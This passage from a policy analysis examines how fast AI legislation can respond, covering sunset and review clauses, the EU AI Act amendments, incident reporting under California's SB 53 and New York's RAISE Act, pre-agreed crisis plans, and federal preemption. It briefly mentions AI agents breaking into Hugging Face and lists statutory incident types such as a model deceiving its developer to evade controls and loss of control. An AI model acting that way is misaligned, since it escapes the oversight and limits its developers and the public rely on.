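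Under these laws, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic could have removed its promise to pause this way even if the promise had been in a framework under SB 53. A developer can also change a commitment before telling the public. Requiring notice before a change takes effect would at least let regulators and the public respond while the old commitment still applies.

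## Scheduled reviews, crisis plans and parallel authorities

An agency can update a threshold or a reporting form, but a larger change in AI policy, such as requiring a licence to train a model, needs a legislature. Legislators can reduce the resulting delay by setting a date for revisiting a law, funding experts who follow AI all the time, agreeing on a plan before a crisis, or leaving several governments free to act separately.

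### Expiry dates and review dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause only requires officials to report by a set date on how the law is working. Either can put an issue back on the agenda when nothing in the news would have.

A sunset clause also changes what happens if legislators can't agree. Normally the existing law continues, so a minority that can block bills can keep an outdated rule in force. With a sunset clause, the same minority can end the rule by blocking its renewal. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. An AI company that disliked a safety law might therefore welcome a sunset clause, unless the law also gave the company something it wanted to keep.

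Renewal does not always involve a serious review, either. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data on cyberattacks, expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November for less than three months, as part of a budget bill. The expiry date forced Congress to act, but this kind of extension left little room to reconsider the law. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft AI bill from June 2026 would extend the law through fiscal 2035.

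The evidence on review clauses is better, and much of it comes from the EU. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), the European Court of Auditors examined 34 laws that four Commission departments had initiated and the EU had adopted between July 2014 and the end of 2016. Thirty-two had a review clause, but it was often unclear what the clause required the Commission to produce. One clause required a full evaluation three years after the law began to apply, while another allowed ten years for a report on implementation. The Commission sent its reports to the European Parliament and the Council, but they seldom responded directly to the Commission.

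Earlier research found that the Commission left many laws unevaluated. *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission* (Van Voorst, 2015) summarises a study of 216 evaluations from 2000 to 2012. By the end of that period, the Commission had evaluated 33% of the major EU laws from 2000–2002. About half of the 216 evaluations considered a law's effects on society, and the rest covered only matters such as whether member states had implemented it. In a similar sample of 220 evaluations, Parliament had used only 34 to steer the Commission, mostly on laws that were already controversial in Parliament. This weakens the case for review clauses, whose main purpose is to bring issues back to politicians who have stopped watching them.

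The Commission may also prefer not to evaluate laws too thoroughly. Mastenbroek (2016) points out that an evaluation can lead to the repeal of a law or to changes the Commission does not want.

Timing is a further problem for AI. The Commission's guidance says an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would grow about 360-fold in that time. A short yearly report on what models can do would be less thorough, but legislators could still use it. Full evaluations are still worthwhile for rules that governments wrote in a hurry. The OECD suggests that in such cases a later review may inform debate better than an assessment made beforehand.

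### How the EU reopened the AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act's own review clauses required the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses needed changing, and to report on the whole law by August 2029. The EU reopened the Act long before then as part of a wider effort to simplify its laws, not because of these reviews. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission has put forward ten packages since February 2025 to simplify EU laws on subjects from agriculture to defence. One of them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act.

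| Rules | Original date | New date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Bans on "nudifying" tools and AI-made child sexual abuse material | – | December 2026 | New |

The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025. Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures* (2026). The Council adopted them on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that they appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, which was six days before the first of the old deadlines.

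The amendments took about seven months from proposal to adoption, compared with 37 for the original Act. They were much smaller, but the approaching deadline probably helped too. If legislators had missed it, companies would have faced duties without the technical standards that explain how to meet them. A deadline in a law can therefore lead to a quick decision, but legislators may agree most quickly on a postponement.

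*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, points out that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The rules for general-purpose models therefore kept their dates. Reopening the Act also sped up one part of it, since the new bans applied just over a year after the Commission's proposal.

Few of Parliament's political groups were fully satisfied. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that conservative, liberal and far-right groups thought the changes did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but they welcomed the ban on nudifying tools.

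In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gave itself more time. Supporters of the rules might share part of this concern, because the delay helps only if the standards are published before the new deadlines, and only one had appeared by October 2026. Meanwhile, job applicants screened by AI must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

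### Standing experts and incident reports

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, which test models and advise officials. An institute can notice a change between scheduled reviews, and its staff don't have to learn the subject after an incident. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, reports that in 2023 the British government committed £100 million over two years to its institute, which it says is less than major AI laboratories spend in a week. Most regulators also lack the computing power to evaluate the newest models independently, so they rely on what developers report or on access developers grant voluntarily.

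Reporting duties reduce this dependence on goodwill. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The 12-day difference between the two general deadlines is small compared with the 7 to 44 months that legislatures took to reach binding decisions, and METR's time horizon would grow by about 7% in that time. In an emergency, however, a 12-day delay could leave officials unable to limit the damage, and even 72 hours may be too long.

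What counts as an incident probably matters more than the deadline. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
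- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not physically injure anyone. It would be hard to fit into the first three categories, and lawyers could argue either way about the fourth. The list also leaves out most blocked attacks and failed safety tests, which may be the only warning of a rare catastrophe. New York partly makes up for this by requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

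Research on policy punctuations gives some reason to think that expertise can make policy steadier. Derek Epp and Frank Baumgartner's *Complexity, Capacity, and Budget Punctuations* (2017) associates complex issues with more punctuated budgets, and greater institutional capacity with less punctuated ones. Legislators can do little about AI's complexity, but they can pay for more capacity. Budgets are different from rules on AI, though, and high-capacity governments may differ from others in many ways besides capacity.

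*Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026) is less encouraging. It covers 20 policy domains in Congress from 1973 to early 2017 and combines records of attention with measures of the capacity of congressional committees and federal agencies. In stable periods, congressional capacity and the presence of agencies reinforced each other. Agencies substituted for congressional capacity only during bursts under unified government, when one party controls the presidency and both chambers. High-capacity agencies then gained disproportionate access. But the structure of attention in each domain followed that domain's history, regardless of how much capacity Congress or the agencies had.

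An institute that has already built up its expertise may therefore have more influence during a burst, but this study gives little reason to expect it to prevent one. The study measures access to Congress, so it cannot show whether expert agencies lead to faster or better laws. The extra influence may also not appear in the next Congress. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 while a Republican remains president.

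### Plans agreed before a crisis

Some AI risks cross borders, and international agreements are usually harder to reach than national laws. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding coordination on the most advanced AI is nearly impossible at present, mainly because the United States and China put national advantage first. A crisis could briefly change that. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis and call preparing for one a second-best approach, but they think governments should have their response ready.

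One proposal is for diplomats to draft a treaty before a crisis. Governments would settle its main obligations and wording while there is little pressure, and leave formal approval for later. The text would be modular, so negotiators could choose the parts that suit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce it where possible.

Under a second proposal, international organisations would write protocols that they can start under their existing mandates, so states would not have to reach a new agreement during the crisis. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks involving AI. A United Nations office for digital technology could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. Crossing an agreed "red line", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, would activate the relevant protocol.

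Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare domestically. Officials would automatically gain temporary powers to demand data and restrict AI systems when specified conditions were met, subject to court limits and strict transparency. AI institutes would have a formal role in crises, and developers would build in ways to shut their systems down. These powers could shorten the lag much more than a draft treaty, because officials could use them immediately.

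The evidence comes mainly from three past crises. During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and authority to intervene, and governments could work through the G20. Officials also understood fairly well how damage spread between banks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization could not enforce a common response, and governments largely acted independently.

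The third case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It badly disrupted the British health service. Private companies led the initial response, in coordination with Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre. A researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but each organisation had to install it, and many had not.

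Three cases cannot show how often preparation works. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for their variety, and the crises also differed in who suffered and how clear the causes were. In another of their examples, a 2016 agreement to phase down chemicals that warm the climate, preparation helped in a more limited way. Diplomats had a draft ready years before governments were willing to agree. The draft sped up the final negotiation but did not make governments willing, and the agreement did not enter into force until more than two years later.

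The main objection is that states may ignore the plan when the crisis comes. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that its use would depend on "political will in the moment". Before COVID-19, nearly every country had accepted the legally binding International Health Regulations. In January 2020 the World Health Organization used the regulations to declare an emergency and advised against travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them anyway. So a protocol that an organisation can start by itself avoids one delay but does not guarantee that anyone will follow it.

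The plan may also be for the wrong crisis. Suppose a government would take 32 months to act without a plan and 12 months with one. If the plan has an even chance of fitting the crisis, and the government has an even chance of using a plan that fits, the plan saves 20 months in one case out of four, and the average lag falls from 32 months to 27. That may be worth the modest cost of drafting, but it does not justify postponing other safeguards. Dividing the plan into modules would make it more likely to fit, which partly answers Romano's criticism that legislators adopt ready-made solutions after a crisis.

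National emergency powers depend less on other countries, but an executive can misuse them. The US government did not detail its reasons when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. If it had published the conditions for such an order in advance, courts and outside experts could have checked whether the facts justified it.

### Whether many governments respond better than one

The argument for parallel authorities is that they weaken coalitions that block change. Opponents can stop a national law by winning in one legislature, but they would have to win in all fifty states to keep any state from acting. If each state independently had a 5% chance of passing a certain law in a given year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would pass it.

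Separate decisions can also make total policy change less uneven. Suppose policy changes in each of the 50 states had a kurtosis of 29, about the same as for US House hearings. If the states acted independently and their changes had the same variance, the kurtosis of the average would be only about 3.5. If they all made the same changes at once, it would remain 29. The actual states are somewhere in between. Copying helps a successful law spread, as it did with companion chatbots, but it also makes the states more likely to change policy in a burst.

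The available comparison between countries supports the opposite conclusion. Jones, E. J. Fagan and Christopher Wlezien (2017) studied national budgets in 24 countries from 1996 to 2011 and found that more federal systems had more punctuated budgets. They found much weaker evidence that proportional elections or a dominant executive had the same effect. They theorize that institutions that make governments less responsive to the public also cause policy to change in larger bursts.

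A possible explanation is that federalism can add either places that can make policy or people who can block it. California can pass an AI law without the consent of Texas or Congress, while a national budget that depends on agreement with regional governments has more potential opponents. If so, the budget study is evidence against systems that share decisions and weaker evidence about states that act separately. The study did not test that distinction or examine technology laws, so the claim that federalism makes AI policy steadier still rests largely on argument.

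Separate state laws also have drawbacks. Companies may have to follow conflicting definitions and reporting rules, which is harder for small firms than for large ones. One state's rules can also affect the whole country if a developer finds it easier to apply them everywhere, even though voters elsewhere had no say. And if the first state to act makes a mistake, many others may copy it into their own laws. A single national standard would avoid most of these problems, and the federal government has intelligence on security threats that states lack.

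These are arguments for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* reports that some members of Congress fear that differing state rules will stifle innovation, while others say preemption would stop states from protecting people in areas such as housing and hiring. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, both strong supporters of preemption, spent about $18 million and $10 million on lobbying on all subjects in the last quarter of 2025. Legis1 also counted 145 AI bills in Congress, only one of which had passed. If Congress blocks state laws before it can agree on federal ones, it will leave a gap in regulation.

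In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. As Brennen recounts, Trump's executive order that December set up the task force to challenge such laws and directed the Commerce Department to consider withholding federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

The threat to funding has not had an obvious effect. By July 2026, states that had passed AI laws that year had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, compared with $921 million for states that had not. States with more funding at risk may have been more reluctant to pass laws, but California alone could reverse the pattern. If it passed a law, as Brennen expected, the average would be $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for the rest. Party control did not explain much either. About 61% of states under full Republican control had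 passed AI laws, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

The most detailed attempt at a compromise was the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) adds that the 269-page draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

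Those audits show why preemption would not necessarily slow the response. At the current pace, METR's time horizon would grow about sevenfold between the yearly audits that Illinois will require, but less than threefold between audits six months apart. The three-year limit would also have worked like a sunset clause, since states could have passed new laws afterwards unless Congress extended the ban. But if the federal rules had proved weak, states could have done little about AI development while the ban lasted.

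The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its argument is strong against an executive order that rests on no act of Congress, but weaker where Congress has given an agency authority over the subject. Smith expects the differences between states to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

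Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it has for the privacy of medical records. Another model is the Clean Air Act, which lets California seek permission to set stricter rules for car emissions. Other states can copy those rules, so manufacturers face two standards instead of fifty. But the arrangement depends on federal consent, and in 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several of California's permissions.

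### How the designs compare

The table separates sunset clauses from review clauses because they act at different stages. The evidence ratings are judgements about the evidence's relevance to AI law.

| Design | Stage of delay it can shorten | Main costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Binding decision, by forcing a vote | A useful law may lapse, and renewals take up legislators' time | Weak: individual cases |
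| Review clause | Notice | Staff time, and reopening a law may postpone its duties | Moderate, but mostly discouraging: Parliament used about one evaluation in six to steer the Commission |
| AI institutes and incident reports | Notice, and preparation for a decision | Public funding, and dependence on what developers disclose | Weak to moderate: studies of budgets and Congress, with no test of speed on AI |
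| Plan agreed before a crisis | Binding decision, and duties in force if the legal powers already exist | Drafting time, a poor fit with the actual crisis, and possible misuse of emergency powers | Weak: a few cases chosen for variety |
| Parallel authorities | The first binding decision by any government | Conflicting rules, compliance costs and copied mistakes | Mixed: several states passed AI laws before Congress did, but federal countries have more punctuated budgets |
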